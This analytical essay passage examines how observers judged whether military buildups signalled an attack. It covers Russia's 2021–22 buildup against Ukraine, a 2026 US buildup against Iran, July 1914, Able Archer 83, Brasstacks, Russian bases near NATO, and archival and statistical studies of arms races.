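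The second buildup could have been a larger version of the first. In early November Ukraine's defense ministry described it as part of Russia's habit of moving units to keep its neighbors under pressure. When Haines briefed NATO ambassadors later that month, some thought it was an exercise or an attempt to frighten Ukraine, and others expected a limited attack at most. Putin told Biden in December that the troops were there for defense, because NATO was expanding eastward.

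### What the secret sources added

American officials had become much more worried by October, though not mainly because of the number of troops. In the middle of that month, Biden's advisers briefed him on assessments based on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. Jones does not say which source supplied each detail. Satellite images could have shown where the units were and that they were collecting ammunition and food, but not their orders.

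The briefing described an attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would suit tanks. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within days, while Russian military intelligence removed President Volodymyr Zelensky and installed a friendly government. A third force would advance to the Dnieper river and a fourth would come from Crimea. After a pause, the army would push farther west and leave Ukraine as a rump state. Gustafson and colleagues add that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours.

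There was also financial evidence. Haines later said that Putin had sharply increased funding for military contingency operations and reserve forces while other needs, such as the pandemic response, went short (*The Washington Post*, August 2022, quoted in Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion*, 2022). Secret spending is a good indicator of intent to attack because it cannot frighten a target that doesn't know about it, and a state that is only applying pressure would get more for its money from tanks that everyone can see.

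Sorting the evidence by how well it fits a campaign of pressure shows why the agencies that had all of it were more worried:

| Evidence | How outsiders learned of it | Would pressure alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks and artillery near the border | Satellite images and social media | Yes |
| Support units and stockpiles | Satellite images, at least in part | Partly, because a convincing threat needs some |
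| Field hospitals and blood supplies | American disclosures in January 2022 | Possibly, but a show of force seldom needs blood |
| Extra money for reserves and operations | Secret intelligence | Poorly, because the target would not see it |
| A plan to seize Kyiv and replace its government | Secret intelligence | Only if it was a contingency plan |
| Staged incidents to justify an invasion | Secret intelligence, later disclosed | Poorly, because a threat needs no pretext for war |

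The main remaining doubt was whether the invasion plan was only a contingency plan, since armies plan for many wars that their leaders never order. The Intercept (2022) reported that the CIA still held in December and January that Putin had not decided to invade, although he was preparing to. Jones, however, writes that CIA director William Burns believed Putin had already made up his mind after meeting Putin's advisers in Moscow and speaking to Putin by telephone in early November. Burns's impression from one visit may well have been stronger than his analysts could support, and he described it after the invasion had proved him right. On either account, the United States knew a good deal about the plan months before its agencies were confident that Putin had decided to carry it out.

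Further disclosures in January and February made an invasion look more likely. Burns told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv, and fly in troops. American officials announced that Russia was recruiting Ukrainian politicians for an occupation government. They also said Russia planned to make a video of a fake massacre, with actors playing mourners. A state that only wanted concessions might leak an invasion plan, but it would have little reason to recruit an occupation government.

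Some of the intelligence suggested that Russia would not attack. American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that troops arriving near the border did not know they might have to fight. Putin had shared the plan with very few people. Anyone who expected orders to flow down the ranks before an attack could have mistaken the troops' ignorance for proof of a bluff. Even a genuine intercept from an ordinary brigade would have been misleading, because the brigade's officers did not know the plan.

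The predicted dates were also wrong at first. Officials suggested 20 January, then 16 February, then some time before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. On 16 February, after Moscow announced that it was withdrawing units, American officials replied that it had recently added perhaps 7,000 troops. Two days later, Biden said he was convinced Putin would attack within days.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

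French military intelligence saw the same troops as the Americans. Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed French officials for *Diplomacy at All Costs*, a study by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. One diplomat recalled that France had seen "exactly the same thing" on the ground. A military officer called the French assessment good "even if we didn't perceive the intent to invade."

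American officials could have closed part of that gap by sharing more of their evidence, but they would not reveal how they had reached their conclusion. They asked the French to trust it, and the French remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. One French officer suspected that Washington wanted to push its allies into something aggressive. France's own intelligence services had trouble checking the American conclusion because they had spent years concentrating on terrorism in Africa. French diplomats were also negotiating over the Minsk agreements, the 2014–15 settlement for eastern Ukraine, and tended to see the Russian troops as pressure to carry out those agreements.

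In the autumn, French officials doubted on military grounds that Russia would invade Ukraine. Its force seemed too small to occupy the country, and an invasion seemed far too damaging to Russia. By January, new American and British intelligence had convinced them that Russia could control the whole country within days. Losing one of their two objections should have made them think an invasion considerably more likely. But they still thought the war would be too damaging for Putin, and their conclusion hardly changed.

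France's chief of defense staff later said his intelligence services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost." They were right that Russia's losses would be heavy. By August 2023, American officials estimated them at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But Putin's decision depended on the losses he expected, so the report that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours was some of the most valuable intelligence of the crisis. American analysts also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and this mistake about military capability may have helped them judge Russia's intentions correctly by making its plan easier to believe.

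German officials argued along similar lines. *A Friendship Betrayed* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) quotes a senior official who took the size of the force as proof that Putin wanted something, but thought his aim was coercion. The official recalled a general view that Putin seemed about to attack but would have "to be crazy to do it." Many of the study's quotations on this point come from the same person, so they are thin evidence for the views of a whole government. Other sources support the same account, however. Gustafson and colleagues report that Bruno Kahl, the head of German foreign intelligence, said in late January that Putin had not yet decided whether to attack, which was also the CIA's view at about that time. Just before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told Burns that it would not happen, and he was in Ukraine when it began. Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice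 president of the same service, told Ukrinform that most European agencies had expected something limited (*All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance*).

Political leaders and intelligence officers in Kyiv disagreed about whether Russia would attack. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said in November that Russia would attack in January or February and that his assessment almost matched the American one. Valery Zaluzhny, the armed forces' commander, wanted to mobilize faster. Zelensky worried that talk of war would wreck the economy, and that a full mobilization would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking him. An adviser later said that Zelensky really did think Putin was bluffing, but these worries gave him reason to sound calm whatever he believed. French officials nevertheless cited Ukraine's public calm as evidence that no invasion was coming.

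Ukrainian planners also expected the main attack in the Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014. They could see the Russian force north of Kyiv but thought it was a diversion. This mistake let Russia begin the northern attack with an advantage of 12 to 1.

The study's publisher, HCSS, concludes that Russia met all the traditional criteria for a credible threat, because it had an interest in subjugating Ukraine, the capability to do so and a record of aggression. HCSS argues that Western governments failed to imagine a large war in Europe. That failure probably explains some of the doubt that Russia would invade, but Russia had also met the same criteria in April 2021 without invading, so they were no help in telling the two buildups apart. The secret evidence did show a difference, but most of the doubters had seen only a summary of it.

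By the end of 2021 the United States and the skeptical allies still disagreed about the intelligence but had agreed to start planning in case it was right. This was sensible, since planning sanctions would not provoke anyone much if the warning proved false. Whether to send weapons was a harder question. French officials feared that arming Ukraine would give Putin a reason to invade, while the United States and Britain sent some weapons. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The routes of attack largely matched the October briefing, but Ukraine counterattacked at Hostomel, and Kyiv did not fall.

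### The United States and Iran, 2026

In early 2026 the United States assembled its largest force of warships and aircraft in the Middle East in decades, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Here's what we know about the buildup of U.S. military assets* (2026). On 13 January, while Iran's government was crushing protests, President Trump said that help was on its way. By 30 January the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln was in the Arabian Sea, and by 20 February a second carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, was near the mouth of the Mediterranean. The dispute had meanwhile shifted to Iran's nuclear program, and the two governments held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 February. Officials said the full force for an attack would be ready by mid-March, according to OPB's *Trump warns of 'bad things' if Iran doesn't make a deal* (2026).

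The American buildup was visible, and the government did little to disguise what the force could do. CNN's sources, in a report relayed by Small Wars Journal, said the buildup was meant to put pressure on Iran during the talks and to have strikes ready if the talks failed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), diplomats in the region at first saw it as a way to pressure Iran, and some officials there found it reassuring. After the Geneva talks, they concluded that Iran would not give up its core positions, including its right to enrich uranium, and they grew alarmed at signs that Washington was preparing for a long conflict.

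The American buildup did not show whether Trump meant to coerce Iran or attack it, because a threat to bomb Iran required the same ships and planes as an attack. Dunlop (2026) noted in *Major US naval, air buildup sets stage for potential Iran war* that the warships, fighters and refueling aircraft would support a sustained campaign. Vandiver (2026) reported in *American air and naval assets head to Middle East* that the military also moved in air defenses. These would protect American bases from retaliation after a strike, but a threat required them too, because Iran would hardly have believed one from a country that had left its bases exposed. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), quoted in RUSI's *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days, Trump says* (2026), estimated that the two carrier groups could fly several hundred strike sorties a day for a few weeks,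 and then asked what the force was for. It could do much more than kill a few leaders, so its size was much better evidence of the kind of attack Trump could order than of whether he would order one.

The negotiations were more informative. Because the threat was conditional, news that Iran would not give way raised the chance of a strike even if no more ships arrived. Trump had also ordered strikes on Iran in 2025, during a war that interrupted an earlier round of talks. An observer who knew both facts had reason to start from a high estimate of that risk.

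Signs about the timing of an attack conflicted. On 19 February, Khaleej Times' *US military moves into place for possible strikes in Iran, say officials* (2026) reported that Trump could strike by that weekend but had given no sign of a decision, and that Iran wanted two weeks to prepare detailed proposals. Trump said the prospects for a deal would be clear within 10 days. The United States and Israel began joint strikes on 28 February, according to This is Beirut's *Inside the Historic 2026 U.S. Military Buildup Leading to the Iran Strikes*. The strikes came three days before Iran's two weeks were up, counting from the Geneva talks. They also came about two weeks before the full force was due, so Trump's public deadline was a better guide to their timing than the military schedule.

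These reports do not establish when Trump decided to attack, or whether an Iranian concession would have stopped him. If he was still undecided in mid-February, even a spy in the White House could have reported only the conditions under which he might attack.

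## Buildups with other or disputed purposes

In the five cases above, the state that massed its forces went on to attack. Russia's mobilization in July 1914 also ended in war, but Germany declared it.

### July 1914

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the 28 June murder of the heir to its throne. With German backing, it sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, first tried to limit its response. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization, then cancelled it that evening in favor of a partial one against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals told him a partial mobilization would disrupt the railway timetables and leave Russia unable to mobilize properly against Germany later. On the afternoon of 30 July he gave in and ordered the general mobilization.

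A mobilized Russian army could have waited behind its border for weeks. The tsar telegraphed Kaiser Wilhelm II that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued. Germany's war plan did not allow its army to wait after mobilizing. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. To do that, German troops had to invade neutral Belgium and seize the rail junction of Liège within days of mobilizing.

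Russia would have called up much the same reservists whether it wanted to restrain Austria or attack Germany, so its general mobilization was very weak evidence of which it intended. But German generals had a reason to act in either case, because each day that Russia mobilized while Germany waited used up part of their six weeks. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop within 12 hours, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia.

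In this account, 1914 is the standard example of the spiral model. David Lloyd George, then a British cabinet minister, later wrote that the nations had slithered into war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railway timetables in *War by Time-Table* (1969). Stephen Van Evera argued in 1984 that an exaggerated faith in the offensive had made every government afraid to mobilize second. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) assigns responsibility to several governments.

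The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had wanted a war for dominance in Europe. Part of his evidence was a meeting in December 1912 at which Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Other historians, including Konrad Jarausch, think Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk in 1914, hoping that Austria could crush Serbia while Russia stood aside but accepting that a continental war might follow. He also wanted Russia to mobilize first, so that Germans would see it as the aggressor. On 1 August the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet wrote in his diary that the government had done this very well.

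Marc Trachtenberg doubts that the mobilization timetables forced anyone into war. He argued in a 1990 article that leaders in St. Petersburg and Berlin understood what a general mobilization would lead to when they made their decisions. Sean McMeekin argued in 2011 that Russia wanted a war that would give it control of the Turkish Straits. Few historians go that far, but Russia had begun secret military preparations by 26 July 1914, and German intelligence noticed some of them.

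The evidence for deliberate risk-taking is stronger than the evidence for an accident. Germany promised Austria its support more than three weeks before Russia mobilized, knowing that Russia might fight. Bethmann urged Vienna to accept talks on the night of 29–30 July, after Britain warned that it might not stay neutral, but later on 30 July Moltke was pressing the Austrians to mobilize against Russia. Fear was also a large part of Germany's reasoning. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways toward the German border, and Moltke expected that within a few years Germany would no longer be able to win. Such fear can lead a security seeker to choose preventive war, so evidence that Germany chose the risk does not prove that it was greedy.

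### Able Archer, 1983

The Soviet Union had to judge whether Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, was only an exercise. It involved few troop movements. Headquarters staffs in Western Europe practiced the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war.

The timing was bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach their command posts within minutes. Since 1981, under a program called RYaN, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had also been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in defense ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked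 for them, though they did not believe in them. Moscow could then mistake reports it had prompted for independent confirmation of its fears.

Soviet forces did take precautions. Warsaw Pact air forces stopped most routine flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready. According to American intelligence, the commander of the Soviet air forces put units in Poland and East Germany on an alert that included preparing to use nuclear weapons immediately, and crews loaded nuclear bombs onto some fighter-bombers. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's senior intelligence officer in Europe, saw part of this activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The exercise ended on schedule, and the Soviet aircraft stood down.

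In May 1984 American agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, partly because Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared for one. But in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States may have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." The board criticized the 1984 analysts for being too confident in dismissing the possibility that Soviet leaders were really afraid. It also thought that officers such as Perroots had made the right choice by instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be.

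Later historians have divided along similar lines. Nate Jones, who pressed for the release of the board's report, treats the danger as real in a 2016 book. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), concludes from the records of former Warsaw Pact countries that Soviet and allied officers knew they were watching an exercise. He also found that RYaN was far from fully working in 1983. Nobody has produced a record of the Politburo discussing an imminent attack that week. The board had good evidence about aircraft but much less about what Soviet leaders believed. Miles's evidence is stronger on those beliefs and weaker on the aircraft.

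The alert fits both views, though each camp tends to understate how well it fits the other's. Commanders who thought an attack very unlikely might still have armed some of their bombers as a limited precaution. The loaded planes therefore suggest that somebody took the possibility seriously, but a leadership that expected a nuclear attack would probably have alerted far more of its forces. The greater danger was a matching American alert. If Perroots had recommended one, Soviet officers would have seen real American aircraft preparing for war during a rehearsal for nuclear war.

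### Brasstacks, 1986–87

Three winters later India held the largest exercise in its history, called Brasstacks, in the Rajasthan desert near Pakistan. Estimates of its size start at about 250,000 troops. General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, the army chief, wanted to try out fast armored forces, which could also have driven west and cut Pakistan in two. Pakistani officers asked about the exercise over the military hotline and thought the answers inadequate.

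Pakistan kept its troops in the field after its own winter exercises ended. In January one of its two armored reserves crossed the Sutlej river and moved north, while the other moved into position farther up the border. Together they could have cut off much of the Indian state of Punjab, where Sikh militants were fighting for independence. Pakistani planners regarded this as defense, since India had much of its armor in the desert and would hesitate to attack from there if Punjab was in danger. Indian leaders, however, saw two strike forces next to their most troubled state. On 23 January India closed the border and began flying troops into Punjab.

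Both armies planned to defend themselves by attacking somewhere else, so each side's defensive deployment was also a credible preparation for an offensive.

The crisis eased quickly once the two governments talked. Delegations met in New Delhi at the end of January, and on 4 February they agreed not to attack each other and to withdraw their troops one sector at a time. Each side could check that the other had left one sector before withdrawing from the next, much as in Kydd's model of reassurance. Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, came to India later that month to watch a cricket match and met Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi. India then held the last phase of Brasstacks anyway, and no attack followed. The diplomats had time to negotiate because neither army's plan required it to attack within days of deploying, as Germany's plan had in 1914.

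Whether Brasstacks was only an exercise is still disputed. P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western army at the time, later claimed that it was meant to provoke a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan has suggested that Sundarji may have wanted a Pakistani response that would justify destroying Pakistan's nuclear program before it produced weapons. *Brasstacks and Beyond* (1995), a study by Indian, Pakistani and American scholars who interviewed participants, found no proof of such a plan and described poor intelligence and communication on both sides. If Sundarji did hope for a war that Gandhi did not want, India had no single intention for Pakistan to discover.

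### Russian bases near NATO

Russia is building bases near Finland, Norway and the Baltic states for units that are mostly still fighting in Ukraine or not yet formed. It announced much of this in advance. In December 2022, after Finland and Sweden had applied to join NATO, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu called for "retaliatory measures", including a new army corps in Karelia, the Russian region east of Finland, according to The Barents Observer's *Shoigu vows more troops near Nordic countries* (2022). A year later, Putin said that Russia had had no problems with Finland but would now, because Russia would be concentrating units in a new Leningrad military district, according to Meduza's *Putin says Russia will have problems with Finland* (2023).

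At first, outside analysts linked the construction to the war in Ukraine. In January 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published satellite images of a new maintenance hall at a depot near Petrozavodsk, the capital of Karelia, and of a growing tent camp at Kamenka. Euromaidan Press' *Russia expands military installations near Finnish border, YLE reveals* (2025) reports that Marko Eklund, a retired Finnish military intelligence officer, thought the depot was supplying old equipment to the front and the camp was preparing soldiers to go there. By June he had concluded that new infrastructure at several places went beyond what Russia needed for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Sky high evidence* (2025). Russia had by then started on permanent buildings at a garrison in Kandalaksha, which are hard to explain as a way of getting soldiers to the front that year.

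On 10 June 2026 the Norwegian, Swedish and Danish broadcasters NRK, SVT and DR and the Estonian news site Delfi published a joint investigation. Meduza's *Joint investigation maps Russia's military buildup along its NATO border* (2026) summarizes the findings, which included new barracks in the Pechenga district next to Norway and barracks, warehouses and hundreds of vehicles near Finland. NRK also used NASA data to measure light at night and found that 16 of the 19 places on Eklund's map had become brighter over the past year. This supports the satellite images but is little evidence of the buildup's purpose. Even as evidence of construction, it would be stronger if NRK had compared those places with ordinary Russian towns.

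The most widely repeated estimates are of the bases' troop capacity. European Pravda's *Russia builds up infrastructure near Europe's border to deploy over 100,000 troops* (2026) puts capacity at 17,000 for Pechenga, up from 7,000, and 115,000 for the whole stretch of border facing northern Europe and the Baltic states. Pasi Välimäki, the commander of the Finnish army, expects room for about 80,000 troops near Finland, compared with roughly 20,000 before. Ukrainian News' *Russia building up military presence near Finland* (2026) reports that a new military town at Novaya Vilga, near Petrozavodsk, would hold 4,000 to 6,000, and Defence24 reports that it could grow to about 15,000 with supporting units.

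These figures measure barracks capacity, so they show how many soldiers Russia could station there after the war, not how many are there now. Several of them, including the figure of 115,000, come from Eklund, so the figures are less independent than the number of news reports suggests.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters published further images, in The Straits Times' *Russia expands military sites near Finland as tensions with Europe mount*, of five locations between the Leningrad region and the Arctic. At Novaya Vilga, Russia was clearing a forest the size of 116 soccer pitches, and at least 13 buildings were visible. Near Petrozavodsk, it had enlarged an equipment store that was already the biggest near Finland. The images also showed new firing ranges at Kamenka, where a brigade had become a division in 2024, and new training areas 16 kilometers from Norway.

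Two analysts who examined those images disagreed about how worrying the work was. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish open-source analysis team, was not overly concerned, because the work matched a reorganization that Russia began in 2024. He expected tens of thousands more troops eventually, but said they were not there yet. William Goodhind of Contested Ground thought the speed and scale of the work indicated that it was a priority, and warned that it would widen Russia's numerical advantage over Finland. Both could be right, since a planned reorganization can also make an army more dangerous.

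### Three explanations for the construction

Some officials see Russia's buildup near the NATO border as preparation for a war with the alliance. Thomas Nilsson, the head of Swedish military intelligence, said the troops were not there "just for show" but for a larger conflict later, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia has increased military buildup near NATO border, investigation reveals*. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the bases would let Russia mass troops at the border sooner once the fighting in Ukraine stops. Danish officers and intelligence officials also spoke of preparation for conflict, but they said they saw no sign that Moscow had decided on one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia can't attack NATO right now* (2026).

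There is wide agreement that Russia is unlikely to attack NATO in the near term. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) judged in February that Russia had no intention of attacking a NATO member in the coming year. Finnish military intelligence thought an immediate threat to Finland in 2026 unlikely, and found that Russia's reforms had not yet added much capability nearby, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Military Intelligence Review 2026* (2026). In July a senior NATO official also saw no sign of an imminent attack, according to The Insider's *NATO does not expect imminent Russian attack but sees troop buildup* (2026). The construction supports this view, because a government that meant to attack next spring would have little use for unfinished apartment blocks and sports facilities. It is much weaker evidence of Russia's intentions for 2030. DR's sources thought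 the danger greatest over the next one to three years, while Europe was still rearming. Moltke's fear of a stronger Russia reflected the same kind of concern, that a military advantage would shrink as a rival grew stronger.

The second explanation is that Russia is responding to Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which more than doubled its land border with the alliance. The timing supports this explanation. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Adapting Russia's armed forces for prolonged confrontation* described Russia's forces facing Finland as minimal until Finland joined. Russia also has important military assets to defend near the border. RUSI's *The Russia-Finland border, a future hot spot after the war in Ukraine?* (2025) predicts that in a Baltic war the Finns would probably counterattack toward Murmansk, home of the Northern Fleet and part of Russia's nuclear force, and could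 cut its supply lines from St. Petersburg. According to Odessa Journal, Kastehelmi saw signs of trenches along the Finnish border, which are more useful for holding ground than for taking it.

Russia's buildup in Karelia can be a response to NATO and still be preparation for a war. If Russia were considering an attack on the Baltic states, Finland's membership would give it a new flank to guard, so it would want more troops and trenches there. Finland's accession explains why Russia began building when it did, but an observer cannot infer from it whether Russia wants only to keep what it has.

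The third explanation is that a much larger army will need housing when it returns from the war. NATO links the new formations to Moscow's goal of 1.8 million military personnel. Experts cited in The Public's *Russia is building military bases capable of accommodating 120,000 troops* suggested that some troops would stay on active duty after the war and move to the new bases. Plans for more than 50 facilities at Novaya Vilga, including homes for soldiers' families, fit this explanation well. However, housing needs alone do not explain the location, since Russia could build barracks in many other places, and Eklund called Karelia a former "military wasteland" for ground forces.

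All three may be partly true. These later observations would help to show which matters most:

| Explanation | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| Preparation for war | Units stay at wartime strength after a ceasefire, and ammunition, bridging equipment and field hospitals move toward the border |
| Response to NATO's enlargement | Russia puts most of the new troops near Finland and the Murmansk railway, builds fortifications, and slows down if NATO keeps its own forces there small |
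| Housing for a returning army | Russia builds just as much at bases far from NATO, sends reservists home and returns to its peacetime training cycle |

Outsiders could now compare the northwest with other regions. Satellite companies also photograph Siberia and the Russian Far East, and if Russia is building barracks there at the same rate, the buildup in the northwest is less unusual. Other evidence will stay ambiguous. Kastehelmi thinks one site near Petrozavodsk is for a new railway brigade, which could help bring an invasion force to the border or keep the line to Murmansk open under attack.

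NATO's own measures will make the second row harder to interpret. Finland has closed its border with Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and moved to expand its wartime reserve to about a million people by 2031. *NATO's Forward Land Forces in Finland* (Särkkä, Linnainmäki et al., 2026) describes a planned Swedish-led battlegroup in the north of the country. If Russia then sends more troops, its motive could be either fear or ambition.

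The absence of massed troops is good evidence against a large invasion but almost no evidence about a small raid. In August 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe went to Moscow to warn Russia against attacking NATO members, according to CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO*. American officials thought Putin might test the alliance in the coming years with something as limited as a cyberattack or a small ground incursion, according to NDTV's *Scare Stories*, and the Kremlin denied it. Mediafax's *Sunt statele baltice în siguranță?* reports that there was no concentration of forces like the one before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but that a limited operation would not need one.

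Brian Nissen, the NATO commander for Poland and the Baltic states, expects the threat to stay low while Russia is fighting in Ukraine, but says it could change quickly after a ceasefire. Trains full of returning soldiers would reach Karelia under any of the three explanations, so their arrival would be much less informative than whether the soldiers then hand in their ammunition and go on leave.

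## Evidence from archives and statistics

Historians write far more about buildups that led to war, or nearly did, than about the rest. Stevenson, in *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914*, compares three periods when the continental powers competed hard to strengthen their armies. The competition of 1866–70 ended in the Franco-Prussian War, and that of 1910–14 in the First World War. The competition of 1887–93, which Stevenson describes as less well known, did not lead to war between them. A reader who knew only the other two might conclude that such competitions always end in war.

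The five attacks described earlier don't show how often such buildups lead to attack. The rate would be 50% if five other buildups had ended quietly over the same years, but only 5% if 95 had. Quiet cases are common. In a 1978 book, Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan counted 215 occasions between 1946 and 1975 when the United States used its armed forces to influence another country without sustained fighting. Few readers could name more than a handful of them. The count doesn't give a rate of attack, because it leaves out wars.

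Official inquiries make the warnings before a surprise attack look more distinctive than they were. Investigators search the files for every report that pointed to the attack, but nobody searches the files of an uneventful year for reports that were just as alarming.

People can also draw opposite lessons from famous cases. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the peacemakers of 1919 blamed an arms race for the First World War and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. They seemed to have been wrong after the 1930s, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. During the Cold War, peace campaigners cited the first lesson and hawks cited the second.

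### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

Archives can show which evidence governments used to judge a rival's intentions, but not how often rivals attacked. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials to study British judgments of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She focused on long-term aims, so her findings may not hold for the last weeks before an attack.

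She tested three explanations. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer hostile aims when a rival's forces grow relative to their own. According to the behavior thesis, they respond to actions other than arming that involve real sacrifice or risk, such as invading a weaker country or signing a binding treaty. Her own "selective attention" thesis is that leaders and intelligence agencies use different evidence. Leaders would rely on what they already believe about the rival and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting its leaders, even though friendliness is easy to fake. Intelligence agencies would judge by the rival's weapons, because they spend most of their effort tracking them and know most about them.

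To test these explanations, Yarhi-Milo sorted judgments of the rival into three categories: expansionist, opportunistic, or content with the status quo. She checked whether the judgments changed when the rival's forces or behavior changed, and whether the documents gave the rival's change as the reason. For example, a change in judgment when the rival signed an arms control treaty would favor the behavior thesis, while a change only after the weapons were gone would favor the capabilities thesis. For the American agencies, she analyzed only the parts about intentions in the National Intelligence Estimates, which state the agencies' joint view. For Britain, she used the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, who combined intelligence from the three armed services.

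Carter's advisers all knew that Soviet forces were growing. According to American estimates, Moscow would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos by 1980 or 1981. Yet none of the three main decision-makers, Carter, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, used the buildup to explain his view of Soviet aims. In February 1978 Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and it did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski soon concluded from Soviet involvement in Africa that Moscow had a larger plan. Vance thought Moscow was exploiting opportunities there, and Carter still agreed with Vance.

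The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind. It was a costly action, as the behavior thesis requires, but Carter also took it personally, because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June. Vance still thought Soviet aims were opportunistic after the invasion. The intelligence agencies based their arguments on the military balance. They disagreed about how strong the Soviet Union was, and those that thought it stronger also thought it more aggressive.

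Reagan's second term is a harder case for the capabilities thesis, because Reagan became much less suspicious while American officials believed that Soviet military power was still growing. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in medium-range missiles, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Reagan cited these actions as reasons for his change of view, along with his liking for Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. None of this persuaded Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The intelligence agencies interpreted Gorbachev's arms proposals as a tactic to slow American weapons programs while the Soviet economy recovered. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did.

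British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934, largely from Hitler's writings and German propaganda, that Hitler meant to overturn the status quo in Eastern Europe. The Chiefs of Staff, reasoning from Germany's rearmament, estimated in April 1938 that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. This made an earlier war seem unlikely, but Hitler went to war in September 1939.

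Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was disastrous and Reagan's impression of Gorbachev served him well, so the cases don't show whether leaders should trust such impressions. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged the rival correctly. She did find that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used those projections as evidence of Soviet intentions, so their estimates partly repeated what they already believed.

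### Objections to the archival method

Documents record the reasons people chose to write down. Carter's advisers may have been influenced by the Soviet buildup without mentioning it, perhaps because everyone present already knew about it. Yarhi-Milo accepts that rearmament forced leaders to ask about the rival's aims and limited their options, even though they rarely treated it as the main evidence of those aims. Some of her evidence also comes from later recollection. Weinberger's private papers were still classified, so she relied on his memoirs and interviews for his views.

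The contrast between leaders and agencies may partly reflect their different jobs. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff had good reason to write about armies. Yarhi-Milo says this division of work prevents a definite conclusion about how the Chiefs inferred Hitler's aims. Several of the American estimates she cites were annual reports on Soviet strategic forces, where we should expect arguments based on missiles. Joint estimates can also hide what individual agencies believed. Private memoranda by analysts who were free to choose their subject would be a better test.

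All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of dictatorships are too closed for a similar study. Global Policy's *Book Review*, which covers the 2014 book that grew out of this research, notes that Yarhi-Milo does not regard her conclusions as definitive. The book also tests a thesis about military doctrine. Like the capabilities and behavior theses, it fails to explain why leaders and agencies judged the same rival differently. That difference, her best-supported finding, suggests that a government hoping to reassure a rival by cutting its forces may persuade the rival's analysts before it persuades the rival's leaders.

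### Do arms races precede wars?

Statistical studies can include the quiet cases that histories leave out. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes involving great powers and asked how many had escalated to war. Paul Diehl and Susan Sample later repeated the exercise with other measures of an arms race and other lists of disputes. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from their counts:

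| Study | Wars among disputes with an arms race | Wars among disputes without one | Likelihood ratio for war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 12.9 |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 2.6 |

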